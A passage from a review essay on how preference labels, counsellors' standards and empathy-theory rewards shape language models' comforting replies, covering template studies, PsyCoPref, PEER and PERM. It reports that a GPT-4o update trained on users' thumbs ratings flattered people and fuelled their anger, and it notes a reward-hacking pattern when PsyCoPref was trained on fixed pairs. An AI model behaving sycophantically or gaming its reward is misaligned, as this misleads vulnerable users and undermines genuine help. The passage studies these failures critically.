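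This supports the claim about comfort, with two reservations. A longer reply has more room for a validating sentence, so the difference may partly reflect length. Validation can also be specific, as in "Of course you feel torn about leaving your mother with your brother," which would fit few other people's situations.

The result also weakens the idea that the problem comes from labelers rating replies to other people's messages, because about two-thirds of the queries came from PRISM, a dataset whose participants rated replies to their own messages.

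The closest evidence that preference labels reward generic comfort concerns familiar text in general. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a finding that annotators tend to prefer replies to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which examines language models' taste as judges, cites the same tendency as "typicality bias". Phrases like "I'm here for you" are highly typical, and even a reward model that learned annotators' preferences perfectly would learn to favor typical text. However, the finding compares equally correct replies, and emotional support has no correct reply, so applying it to comforting messages is an inference.

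### Questions and the single exchange

Labelers who see only one exchange will probably rate replies that ask questions lower, because a question delays the help and the labeler never sees the user's answer. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found the expected pattern in UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of preferred replies and 18.4 percent of dispreferred ones.

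They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on general conversations, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, saving copies along the way. Each copy wrote the supporter's next turn at points in 100 ESConv conversations, and GPT-4 classified those turns. Human supporters had asked follow-up questions in 27.9 percent of turns, compared with 20.0 percent for the model after fine-tuning and 16.0 percent after DPO. The longer DPO ran, the less the model agreed with the human supporters about when to ask (a correlation of −0.70 with training steps). The amount of fine-tuning made no difference to this agreement.

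Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes the moves people use to check that they understand each other. Their figures don't entirely fit this conclusion. Turns that simply acknowledged the seeker, such as "I see", rose from 12.1 percent to 19.1 percent after DPO, compared with 12.9 percent for human supporters. The complaint about generic comfort would predict this combination of fewer questions and more signs of understanding, though the margins of error overlap for both changes.

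The single-exchange explanation remains an inference, because Shaikh and colleagues did not vary how much of a conversation the labelers saw. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model, which can't get impatient with a question but may have learned from people who do.

The idea that one overall choice hides empathy has less support. Shayegani and colleagues analysed the 672 conversations in SENSE-7 and found that users' ratings of empathy correlated at 0.64 with their satisfaction. So an overall verdict carries quite a lot of information about empathy, at least when it comes from the user and covers the whole conversation. As in much of the therapy research, the same people gave both ratings, which probably raises the correlation.

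### The ten tactics

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, measured how similar models' comforting replies are by comparing their empathy tactics, which describe what a sentence does for the person seeking support. They drew up an initial list of tactics from research on empathy and social support, and three raters revised it into a final list of ten while coding real replies.

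| Tactic | What the supporter does | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Voices their own reaction, such as being sorry | X |
| Empowerment | Praises the seeker's character or ability to cope | E |
| Validation | Reassures the seeker that the feeling is normal or justified | V |
| Information | Offers facts or resources | I |
| Paraphrasing | Restates the seeker's situation or feelings | P |
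| Reappraisal | Suggests another way to see the situation | R |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience of their own | |
| Advice | Proposes something the seeker could do | A |
| Assistance | Offers to do something personally | |
| Questioning | Asks in order to understand better | |

The letters turn a reply into a string. A reply that paraphrases, validates and then advises becomes PVA, with repeats of the same tactic in a row counted once. Gueorguieva and colleagues then searched for a pattern that would match as many replies as possible and cover as much of each as possible. The opening of the pattern they found is

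X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means the tactic is optional, and a plus sign means one or more tactics from the brackets in any order. So the reply may start by saying sorry, then paraphrases or validates, may add sympathy or encouragement, and then gives advice, information or more paraphrasing. The full template allows up to two further rounds of encouragement followed by advice.

The first study used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and three models wrote 303. The second study used 1,000 posts and compared replies from three newer models with the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post. Human raters coded the tactics in the first study, and a language model coded them in the second. Only the first study included participants'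 ratings of empathy, which were on a 5-point scale.

| Writer | Average words | Replies matching the template | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: freelancers | 234 | 40% | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 83% | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 147 | 85% | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 90% | 4.20 |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 183 | 6% | |
| GPT-4o | 179 | 69% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 168 | 83% | |
| Qwen3 32B | 120 | 60% | |

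Where a model's reply matched, the template covered between 81 and 92 percent of it. The second study is an important check, since the researchers had built the template on the first study's replies and it still matched most of the newer models' output. (All six models are now old.)

The 6 percent figure for Reddit commenters exaggerates the contrast because the template has no place for self-disclosure, which 68 percent of them used. A comment that opens with a personal story can't match. The models in the first study never disclosed anything and had no experiences to disclose. That study gives a fairer comparison, with 40 percent for freelancers against 83 to 90 percent for models, though even there the freelancers were told to write as a close friend and the models as a peer supporter.

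The template also fixes the order of moves but not their content, and the models paraphrased the seeker's post in at least 97 percent of the first study's replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues reject a comparison with an automated voicemail message for this reason. They found that models structure their replies in much the same way for everyone, but a shared structure is only part of what makes a reply generic.

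### What the raters liked

The 500 people who gave the empathy ratings worked under nearly the same conditions as ordinary preference labelers. They were strangers to the seeker, saw one post and one reply at a time, and didn't know who had written the reply. They rated the models' replies almost half a point higher than the freelancers'.

Length can't explain this, because the replies from Llama and Qwen were much shorter than the freelancers' and still scored higher. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research showing that language models prefer longer answers when they act as judges, which led other researchers to develop scoring that corrects for length. The PsyCoPref model's lead over GPT-4o also vanished once their replies were of similar length. Those results concern language models as judges. Human raters of comforting messages may care less about length, and users in SENSE-7 didn't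 rate longer replies any higher.

Gueorguieva and colleagues call the template "well-liked", but their comparison doesn't show that. Raters liked the models' replies, which followed the template, but the models may also have written more fluently or stuck more closely to the point. A better test would compare ratings of the 40 percent of freelancers' replies that match the template with ratings of the freelancers' other replies.

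If people do like the template, it may be because it is good. Hill's model recommends roughly the same thing, acknowledging someone's feelings before advising them, and a person in distress doesn't necessarily want originality. The templated reply was tolerable to all ten imaginary labelers, so a model that can't tell which Emily it is answering might do well to choose it. The model could instead find out by asking, which makes the shortage of questions in preferred replies a more serious criticism of preference data than the abundance of warmth.

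People may also get tired of a template when they see it repeatedly. Each rater saw between four and eight replies, to different posts and from a mix of writers, so they had little chance to get tired of it. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several conversations, and Zhan and colleagues found that people were less willing to come back to a model that repeated its tactics from turn to turn.

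### When users' thumbs were the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is close to letting seekers do the labeling. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

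OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies. Its tests before release had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

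The episode suggests that having users supply the labels does not remove the preference for comfort and may strengthen it. But OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Sycophancy is poor evidence that preference labels produce generic replies. Sycophantic replies can do harm, but they are often specific to the user. For example, a reply that fuels someone's anger has to address what that person is angry about.

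### Where the comfort enters training

Preference labels may not be the only source of this warmth. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran ELEPHANT on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows what percentage of the models' replies to open-ended requests for advice contained emotional validation. Among human replies, 19.3 percent did.

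| Model | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 22.0 | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 26.4 | 83.9 | 89.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.9 | 64.9 | 61.2 |

Most of the increase in validation came during fine-tuning, before any preference training. The first column is somewhat too low because pretrained models often wrote gibberish, but even among their coherent replies, only 37 to 47 percent validated the user, so the increase was still large. Preference training then lowered the rate in two models and raised it in one. It did matter in some cases. For example, when OLMo answered people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, preference training raised validation from 74 to 88 percent.

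Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity in the models that accompanies agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Chosen replies activated it more than rejected ones in all three model families, so the preference labels did lean toward sycophancy. But the fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

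Yang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so a small model that copies their replies could pick up the effects of preference labels secondhand. As a first check, they scored a Stanford dataset of human preferences, which scored lower than both kinds of training data. This is weak evidence against the secondhand explanation, but it doesn't rule that explanation out, because nobody outside those companies can see what labels they used.

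Research on the variety of models' answers points the other way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a paper about models that keep giving characters the same names, cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the diversity of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. After preference training, the model's repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in one benchmark. These results are compatible with Yang's, since how often a model validates people is separate from how many ways it does so. Perhaps models learn to comfort people in fine-tuning, and preference training then narrows them to one way of doing it, but this is a guess because neither study measured both frequency and variety.

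Rubrics, including those based on psychology, could also produce templated replies. If a judge gives one point each for validating, paraphrasing and suggesting a next step, the highest-scoring reply does all three, whatever the seeker has written. Replacing preference labels with such a rubric might well increase the generic comfort the developer was trying to avoid.

### A study that could separate the causes

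An experiment would have to start from one pretrained model and change one thing at a time. Some copies would learn from replies written by people and others from replies written by a preference-trained model. The researchers would then train each copy on the same preference pairs, but with labels from different sources: outsiders who see one exchange, outsiders who know what the seeker wanted, the seekers themselves, and a judge with a rubric. After every stage, each copy would answer new seekers, and the researchers would count how many replies match the template.

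| Suspected cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Matches are common before preference training, and rarer in copies that learned from people |
| Labelers who don't know the seeker's needs | Matches increase with outsiders' labels, but less when outsiders know what the seeker wanted or seekers do the labeling |
| Length | Matches stop increasing when both replies in every pair are equally long |
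| Rubrics | Matches increase most when the judge gives a point for each tactic |

Researchers could test whether replies are generic by showing people a seeker's message with two replies, one written for that seeker and one written for somebody else with a similar problem. If people could pick out the right one only about half the time, the replies would be generic. This test would be more direct than counting matches to the usual order, since a reply can follow that order and still be full of detail.

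The full experiment would be expensive, mainly because seekers would have to label replies during real conversations. Zhan and colleagues have released a program that tags the ten tactics with an average F1 score of 0.80 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). Running it on the model copies that Yang and colleagues used, and on existing preference pairs, would be a cheaper start. If chosen replies match the template no more often than rejected replies of the same length, the template probably doesn't come from preference labels.

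## The case for training on counsellors' standards

If ordinary labelers reward comfort because they can't tell what else a seeker needs, a developer could turn to counsellors, who learn when to ask a question, when to hold back advice and when to send someone to a doctor. Their standards also address the complaint about generic comfort. Under the principles behind PsyCoPref, replies score lower for canned language and higher for open-ended questions, whereas UltraFeedback's preferred replies contained fewer questions than the rejected ones.

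Zhang, Eack and Chen give two reasons not to train a model by copying counsellors, though that would be simpler than scoring its replies by counsellors' standards. Most real sessions are confidential, and therapists differ so much in training and experience that a transcript may not be a good example to copy.

### Classifiers of empathy as rewards

Early work had professional standards but very few professionals to apply them. In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a model called PARTNER to rewrite peer supporters' replies on TalkLife to show more empathy. Six graduate students in clinical psychology wrote 180 example rewrites, too few to train on, so the team kept them for testing. For training, the team used a classifier built on EPITOME. The classifier scores a reply from 0 to 6 and is right about 80 percent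 of the time.

PARTNER's reward was the rise in that score, plus terms for fluency, coherence and specificity. Without these terms, the policy could have raised the score by adding "That must have been really hard for you" to every reply. The specificity term partly measures how well a second language model can reconstruct the seeker's message from the reply alone. "I understand how you feel" scores badly because it could answer almost any message.

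PARTNER raised the empathy score by 1.64 points on average, compared with 0.75 for the same model before reinforcement learning. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the gain, so the figure mostly shows that training worked as intended. The replies also became less varied, and removing the specificity term made almost no difference to measured specificity. Clinical psychology students preferred PARTNER's rewrites to those of other systems for empathy, but chose human experts' rewrites over PARTNER's 80 to 90 percent of the time. In one case, PARTNER turned "What happened between you two?" into "That's awful. What happened between you two? What caused you to break?" The rewrite adds emotion and exploration, but it asks the same thing twice, which a counsellor probably would not do.

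Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, kept EPITOME's three mechanisms but changed the target. Their system, EmpRL, earns reward for matching the level of empathy in a human listener's reply, not for exceeding it. Three classifiers estimate the probability that the new reply has the same level as the human one on emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. The reward is in effect the product of the three:

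reward = p(reactions match) × p(interpretations match) × p(explorations match)

Three probabilities of 0.9, multiplied together, give a reward of 0.73. If the last one drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08, so a policy loses most of its reward when it asks a question where the human listener asked none. This stops the policy from expressing too much empathy. But the human listeners were the crowdworkers of EmpatheticDialogues, so the policy is trained to match their habits.

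Three graduate students from the research team gave EmpRL 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model about 36 times its size and 4.19 for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The students agreed only modestly in their ratings. They also didn't rate EmpRL's base model without the reward, so the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed.

### How PsyCoPref turns principles into pairs

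PsyCoPref replaces the classifier with written principles and a much larger judge. Zhang, Eack and Chen first called it PsychoCounsel-Preference, and Zhang and colleagues published it in the Findings of ACL 2026 in July.

The messages come from counselling websites and existing datasets, excluding duplicates and anything shorter than 100 or longer than 1,000 characters. Anxiety, depression and family conflict are the most common topics. Only 529 of the 26,483 messages, or 2 percent, concern crises such as self-harm and domestic violence, where professional judgment probably matters most.

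For each message, four models each had to reply as a psychotherapist in a session. GPT-4o then graded the four replies side by side, on one principle at a time.

Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write the seven principles, but GPT-4o applied them.

| Principle | What earns a high grade |
|---|---|
| Empathy | Reflects the client's emotions and treats them as legitimate |
| Relevance | Mentions details of the client's situation and avoids canned wording |
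| Clarity | Uses plain language and keeps to the essentials |
| Avoiding harm | Contains nothing likely to distress or endanger the client |
| Self-exploration | Asks open-ended questions and paraphrases to deepen understanding |
| Autonomy | Points to the client's strengths and encourages initiative |
| Stage of change | Explores doubts in someone undecided, and reinforces progress in someone who has already changed |

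A reply's overall score is the average of its seven grades. Keeping only pairs whose replies differed by at least one point left 34,329 for training and 2,324 for testing.

Averaging the scores can favour a harmful reply. A reply that scores 5 on six principles and 1 on avoiding harm averages 4.4, so it would beat a reply that scores 3 on all seven and be marked as the better one in the dataset. GPT-4o would probably mark a harmful reply down on other principles too, but the averaging rule doesn't guarantee this. Zhang, Eack and Chen acknowledge that the weight of each principle should ideally depend on the clinical case.

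The two psychotherapists who checked the labels agreed with each other on 174 of 200 pairs, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4o, but they saw only about half a percent of the dataset. The remaining labels reflect counsellors' standards only to the extent that GPT-4o applied the principles as the people who wrote them would.

### What the policy learned

The best policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with iterated DPO, beat GPT-4o in 87 percent of comparisons, and in 77 percent when the prompt asked for replies of similar length. Ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs only matched GPT-4o at similar length, so reply length can't explain all of the improvement from iterated training.

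GPT-4o judged these comparisons by the same principles it had used to label the training data, so a high win rate partly shows that the policy learned GPT-4o's preferences. The psychotherapists' comparison is better evidence. They judged 200 pairs of replies in shuffled order, half of them similar in length. They preferred the trained model overall and on nearly every principle, but found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's when length was unrestricted. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 82.5 percent of the time.

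Two of the published examples are less flattering. In one, a client describes growing paranoia, including a fear that family members will kill them, and suspects something worse than anxiety. The trained model acknowledges the distress, asks about other symptoms and offers to look for triggers. Zhang, Eack and Chen prefer this to GPT-4o's similar but less detailed reply. Neither reply suggests seeing a doctor. This may be because the prompt told both models that they were already the client's psychotherapist, but a person using a chatbot is not talking to a psychotherapist.

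In the other example, a client says that fear of choosing wrongly leaves them stuck. The trained model gives this client, who already struggles to choose, a lot of choices to make. It answers with about ten questions and an exercise timed in seconds, then asks which of its ideas would be most helpful to explore.

When the researchers trained on the fixed pairs, the win rate rose and then fell for both model sizes, a pattern they associate with reward hacking. The policy can keep widening the gap between chosen and rejected replies after this has stopped improving what it writes. Even with better standards, then, training evidently still has to stop at the right time. Performance was steadier with pairs made from the policy's own replies.

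### Scoring the reasoning as well as the reply

A counselling supervisor would want to know why a trainee said something, not only what they said. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a reward. Its policy writes out three steps before it replies. It identifies the seeker's problem and the stage of the conversation, infers the seeker's emotion from the text and sometimes a photograph of their face, and chooses a support strategy based on Hill's helping skills.

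GPT-4o wrote reasoning and replies for 5,467 dialogues to provide training data for the reward model, UnifiReward. Twenty trained crowdworkers marked each reasoning step true or false and compared each new reply with the original. No clinician labeled the data, so the psychological grounding is in the reasoning steps. UnifiReward judges the steps and then the reply in one pass, so that it can detect when the reasoning indicates a need for comfort but the reply gives advice.

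| What UnifiReward scores | Maximum reward | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the conversation | 0.5 | Catches 67% of faulty steps |
| Inference of emotion | 0.5 | Catches 30% of faulty steps |
| Choice of strategy | 0.5 | Catches 43% of faulty steps |
| Final reply, compared with a reference | 0.5 | Gives the right verdict out of four 62% of the time |
| Complete format | 1.0 | |

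The seeker sees only the final reply, which accounts for a sixth of the maximum reward. UnifiReward also catches only 30 percent of faulty readings of the seeker's emotion, so a policy could often misread people and still earn the full reward. GPT-4o catches only 4 percent, which suggests the task is hard.

Wang, Liu and colleagues noticed that replies became repetitive as training went on. They therefore divide the reward according to how similar a reply is to others in its group and to earlier messages:

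adjusted reward = reward / [(1 + τ × similarity to history) × (1 + τ × similarity to group)]

The factor τ is close to 0 for very short replies and close to 1 for longer ones, so a reply like "hello" isn't penalised. A long reply that earns full marks but whose two similarity scores are both 0.5 keeps 1.33 of its 3 points. The history includes the seeker's own messages, so a reply that accurately paraphrases the seeker also loses a little reward.

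On SAGE, the test with simulated seekers from *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, the untrained Qwen3-VL model scored 72.5 with a plain prompt. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 26.0. Training with UnifiReward, the reward based on counselling steps, brought it back to 73.5, and adding the repetition penalty raised it to 85.1. Nearly all of the gain over the original model came with the penalty. On another benchmark, the safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6 when the penalty was added, perhaps because good replies to people at risk tend to resemble one another.

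### Separating the strategy from its wording

A supporter can choose the right strategy and word it badly. Asking a question may suit someone whose father is in hospital, but "How are you holding up?" is kinder than "What's wrong with him?" In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that a single preference pair mixes errors of strategy with errors of wording. They train one model to choose the strategy and another to write the reply, each with its own pairs.

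The preference pairs come from mistakes made by models fine-tuned on ESConv. Three psychologists labeled and explained examples of common errors, and a language model used these examples to classify the rest. Replies with an unsuitable strategy went into 21,370 strategy pairs. Replies that lacked empathy, moved on from the seeker's emotion too early or followed a template went into 11,887 wording pairs. In about a third of the wording pairs, a reply was rejected for following a template, which makes this an unusually direct attempt to train models not to give generic comfort.

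In every pair, however, the better option is whatever the original ESConv supporter, a crowdworker, did. The psychologists only defined what a bad reply looks like. The chosen replies are also about 50 percent longer than the rejected ones, so the wording model could lower its loss partly by writing longer replies.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues say that training strategy and wording together can make the choice of strategy worse. Judging by DPO's formula, the problem may be milder. If both replies in a pair begin with the same strategy label, the label's contribution to the score cancels out, so the pair has no direct effect on which strategy the policy picks. Damage is more plausible when the labels differ and a well-worded reply is rejected because its strategy was wrong.

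Separation helped on most measures. With Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how much the model overused certain strategies fell from 0.28 to 0.15, and an LLM judge's empathy rating rose from 2.41 to 2.64 out of 5. The judge's helpfulness rating fell from 2.28 to 2.17. Three licensed psychology experts compared 100 pairs of replies and preferred the separated system on fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. But the error classifier labeled only 27 percent of the system's replies error-free, about 7 percentage points more than after fine-tuning alone.

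### Counselling over several sessions

A stated limitation of PsyCoPref is that it covers only single replies, while counsellors work with clients over weeks. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize good counselling across six sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which clients learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Its 118 cases come from textbooks, the American Psychological Association's website and a synthetic dataset. Each of its 13,893 test items gives the reward model a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchange.

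In each pair, the good reply is what the counsellor in the case said. Language models wrote the bad replies, each with a subtle fault based on one of 21 kinds of negative experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. Three licensed CBT practitioners looked at 200 pairs and picked the counsellor's reply in 86, 92 and 94 percent of them.

The top-ranked reward model, a general-purpose one, chose the counsellor's reply over a single bad reply 86.5 percent of the time, and over four bad replies 67.0 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that testing on simple pairs overestimates reward models. But much of the drop is expected because the model has to win four comparisons instead of one. If its mistakes were independent, a model that is right 86.5 percent of the time on pairs would beat all four bad replies only 56 percent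 of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, used as a judge, scored 78.0 percent on pairs and 73.4 percent against four, while independent mistakes would give 37 percent.

Six leading reward models averaged 85.8 percent on pairs in which the therapist misbehaved, for instance by judging the client, but only 79.4 percent on pairs in which the treatment itself did harm, for instance by making problems worse. Giving three LLM judges relevant reference material on CBT improved all of them, while showing them two worked examples made all of them worse.

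A benchmark is useful to a developer if reward models that score well on it also lead to better replies. Zhou and colleagues had four policies write 16 replies to each prompt, let each reward model pick one, and measured how closely the picks resembled a counsellor's actual reply. Rankings on PRMB correlated with the results at 0.700, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench2, a general benchmark. Judging by the reported p-values, only nine reward models were compared, so a single swap in the ranking could account for the difference. The study measured resemblance with BERTScore, which compares wording and meaning, so a good reply that took a different approach from the counsellor's would score badly. The experiment also involved no clients.

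PRMB's ranking also leaves out the reward models trained on PsyCoPref, so it can't show whether standards learned from single messages still work in a fifth session.

### Clinicians and deployed models

Most research datasets involve clinicians in only a few hundred examples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger effort for an update to GPT-5. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated the models' replies, or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior in three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post whether it used the clinicians' ideal replies as examples for the model to copy, as a standard for a reward, or as test material.

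Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the updated model gave 39 percent fewer undesired replies on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 42 percent fewer on emotional reliance and 52 percent fewer on self-harm and suicide. These comparisons reflect every difference between the two models, so the reductions can't be attributed to clinicians' input alone.

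OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger improvement. On hard mental health conversations, compliance with its guides rose from 27 percent for the previous GPT-5 to 92 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the clinicians' ratings, which used a different baseline model. A model trained toward a written guide will also naturally do well on a test that uses the same guide.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. That is a modest rate for a choice between two options, especially in emergencies, where one might expect professional standards to be clearest. PsyCoPref's two therapists agreed 87 percent of the time, but the one-point rule had already removed their hardest cases.

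Standards also differ between projects. OpenAI's post gives an example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply says plainly that this can't happen, offers steps to calm the panic, and suggests a doctor, a trusted friend or a crisis line. PsyCoPref's preferred reply to a paranoid client instead explores the fears. That client, unlike OpenAI's user, already knows that the thoughts are illogical. But the contrast still shows how much the preferred reply depends on whether the standard is written for a therapist in a session or for a chatbot whose user may have nobody else.

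OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extends the work to risks that emerge gradually. It describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a summary, how much to include and how long to use it, which labels on single replies could not have taught the model. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe replies increased by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they increased by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

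### Whether counselling standards suit everyday comfort

Most people who tell a chatbot about a bad day haven't asked for counselling. A reply to Emily that scored well on all seven PsyCoPref principles would reflect her feelings, invite her to explore them, affirm her strengths and gauge her readiness to change. She might find this exhausting if she only wanted to mention a quiet afternoon. Kumar and colleagues found that seekers' ratings barely agreed with experts', which gives this worry some support.

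Some researchers partly concede the point. Zhang, Eack and Chen intend their model's replies as drafts for therapists to review rather than send straight to clients. Wang, Liu and colleagues say PEER should comfort people as a friend or relative would, even though its strategies come from a counselling model.

One answer is that a developer could drop the specifically therapeutic standards for casual conversation and keep those that suit any conversation. Zhang, Eack and Chen treat self-exploration, autonomy and stage of change as therapeutic, and empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm as basic requirements for an AI. But those four basic requirements are close to what a careful general labeler would already look for, so a standard limited to them would draw less on counsellors' expertise.

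Another answer is to use clinical standards only in conversations where they are needed. OpenAI does something like this when it sends sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warns that detecting such rare cases means accepting some false alarms. The approach is sensible for emergencies, but it depends on the seeker giving some sign of trouble, so Emily's message about a sleeping baby and a peaceful house would go to the everyday model.

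## The case for scoring replies by a theory of empathy

Counselling standards describe a good counselling session, which Emily hasn't asked for. A theory of empathy applies more widely. Barrett-Lennard's cycle, for example, applies whenever one person tries to understand another, even if the subject is a remark about a sleeping baby. Some researchers therefore use a theory to choose the parts of the score, and have a language model grade each part.

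The fullest example is PERM, which Wang and colleagues posted in January 2026 and published in the Findings of ACL that July. They argue that earlier rewards scored only one side of the conversation. They say that rewarding warm wording produces the templated reply to Emily, while rewarding the seeker's reaction produces practical help without feeling. Their example of the second failure is unconvincing, since the supposedly cold reply offers Emily "a chat, some advice, or just a listening ear". Their general point is more plausible, because the steps of the cycle can fail separately.

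### What PERM's judges grade

During training, the policy receives Emily's message along with a short profile and a description of the situation, both added by GPT-4o. The description mentions a "rare quiet moment", so the guess that she was tired had some basis, though a real chatbot would seldom get such a hint. GPT-4o-mini then grades the policy's written analysis of her state, and its reply, on the three steps of the cycle, from 1 to 5.

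| Step | What the judge reads | A grade of 2 | A grade of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonation | The analysis | Names the emotion but not the reason for it | Explains the emotion by the seeker's values or identity |
| Expression | The reply | Sounds like a polite customer service agent | Reads like a line from a great novel |
| Reception | The reply, from the seeker's point of view | Leaves the seeker's mood unchanged | Moves the seeker, who wants to keep talking |

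The top grades suit serious problems better than minor ones. To get a 5 for resonation, the analysis has to connect the event to something like the seeker's dignity or need for autonomy, so a policy could learn to read deep significance into minor events such as a burnt dinner. The reception rubric partly guards against this, because a reply that feels like intrusive analysis gets a 1. But its top grade also requires the seeker to be eager to continue, which rewards keeping people in the conversation whether or not that is good for them.

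The judge is given the same profile and situation as the policy, and nothing more about how Emily feels. A high grade for resonation therefore means that the policy's guess about her resembles the one GPT-4o-mini would make.

The bystander grade comes from a separate prompt with no psychology in it. The judge gives up to 20 points each for usefulness, clear structure, brevity, neutrality and accuracy. For neutrality, it is told to check that the reply is based on the text and not on "assumptions about emotions or intent". This can conflict with the reception grade, which is higher for replies that address a need the seeker hasn't stated. Calling Emily's afternoon "bittersweet" could raise the reception grade and lower the bystander grade.

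### How the grades become one reward

PERM converts every grade to a number between 0 and 1, then combines them:

empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

reward = empathy + 0.5 × (bystander − 1)

The first line is a harmonic mean, an average pulled toward the lowest number. Suppose a policy badly misreads Emily but writes her an excellent reply, and scores 0.25 for resonation and 1 for both expression and reception. The harmonic mean is 3 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, whereas a plain average would be 0.75. If the bystander score is 0.5, the penalty is 0.25, and the reward drops to 0.25.

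This policy gains most by improving its weakest step. Raising resonation from 0.25 to 0.5 would lift the harmonic mean from 0.5 to 0.75, while the plain average would rise by only 0.08. Lowering expression from 1 to 0.75 instead would reduce the harmonic mean by less than 0.03. The harmonic mean fits the theory well, since the cycle breaks down if any one step fails.

If a grade of 1 becomes 0, the harmonic mean requires dividing by zero. Wang and colleagues say that they normalize the grades, but give neither the conversion nor a rule for zero. A program could treat the harmonic mean as 0 in that case, and a single bottom grade would then make the whole empathy score 0. If they instead divide each grade by 5, the lowest possible score is 0.2, and grades of 1, 5 and 5 give 0.43. A judge that wrongly gave one good analysis a 1 would therefore lower the score much more under the first conversion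 than under the second.

The policy also loses 0.001 for every token (a word or piece of a word) beyond 768, a length few comforting replies would reach. Training used 3,000 opening messages, took less than six hours on four GPUs and cost under $30 in judge fees.

### What each grade contributes

Wang and colleagues removed one grade at a time, retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on EQ-Bench3.

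| Reward | Overall (out of 100) | Depth of insight (out of 20) | Warmth (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.1 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Full PERM | 66.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| Without resonation | 62.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Without expression | 66.2 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Without reception | 65.6 | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Without bystander | 64.9 | 13.4 | 13.1 |

(The paper's text gives 11.7 for warmth without expression, but in its table that number belongs to the row for reception.)

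Removing resonation hurts the policy most, erasing 4.3 of the 6.5 points it had gained and leaving it level with a policy trained on a general reward model. The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect a little. In one scenario, about a teenager who won't do the dishes, the model must describe what both people are thinking and feeling before it decides what to do. A policy trained to write such analyses should do well there, but a seeker in an ordinary chat would see only the reply.

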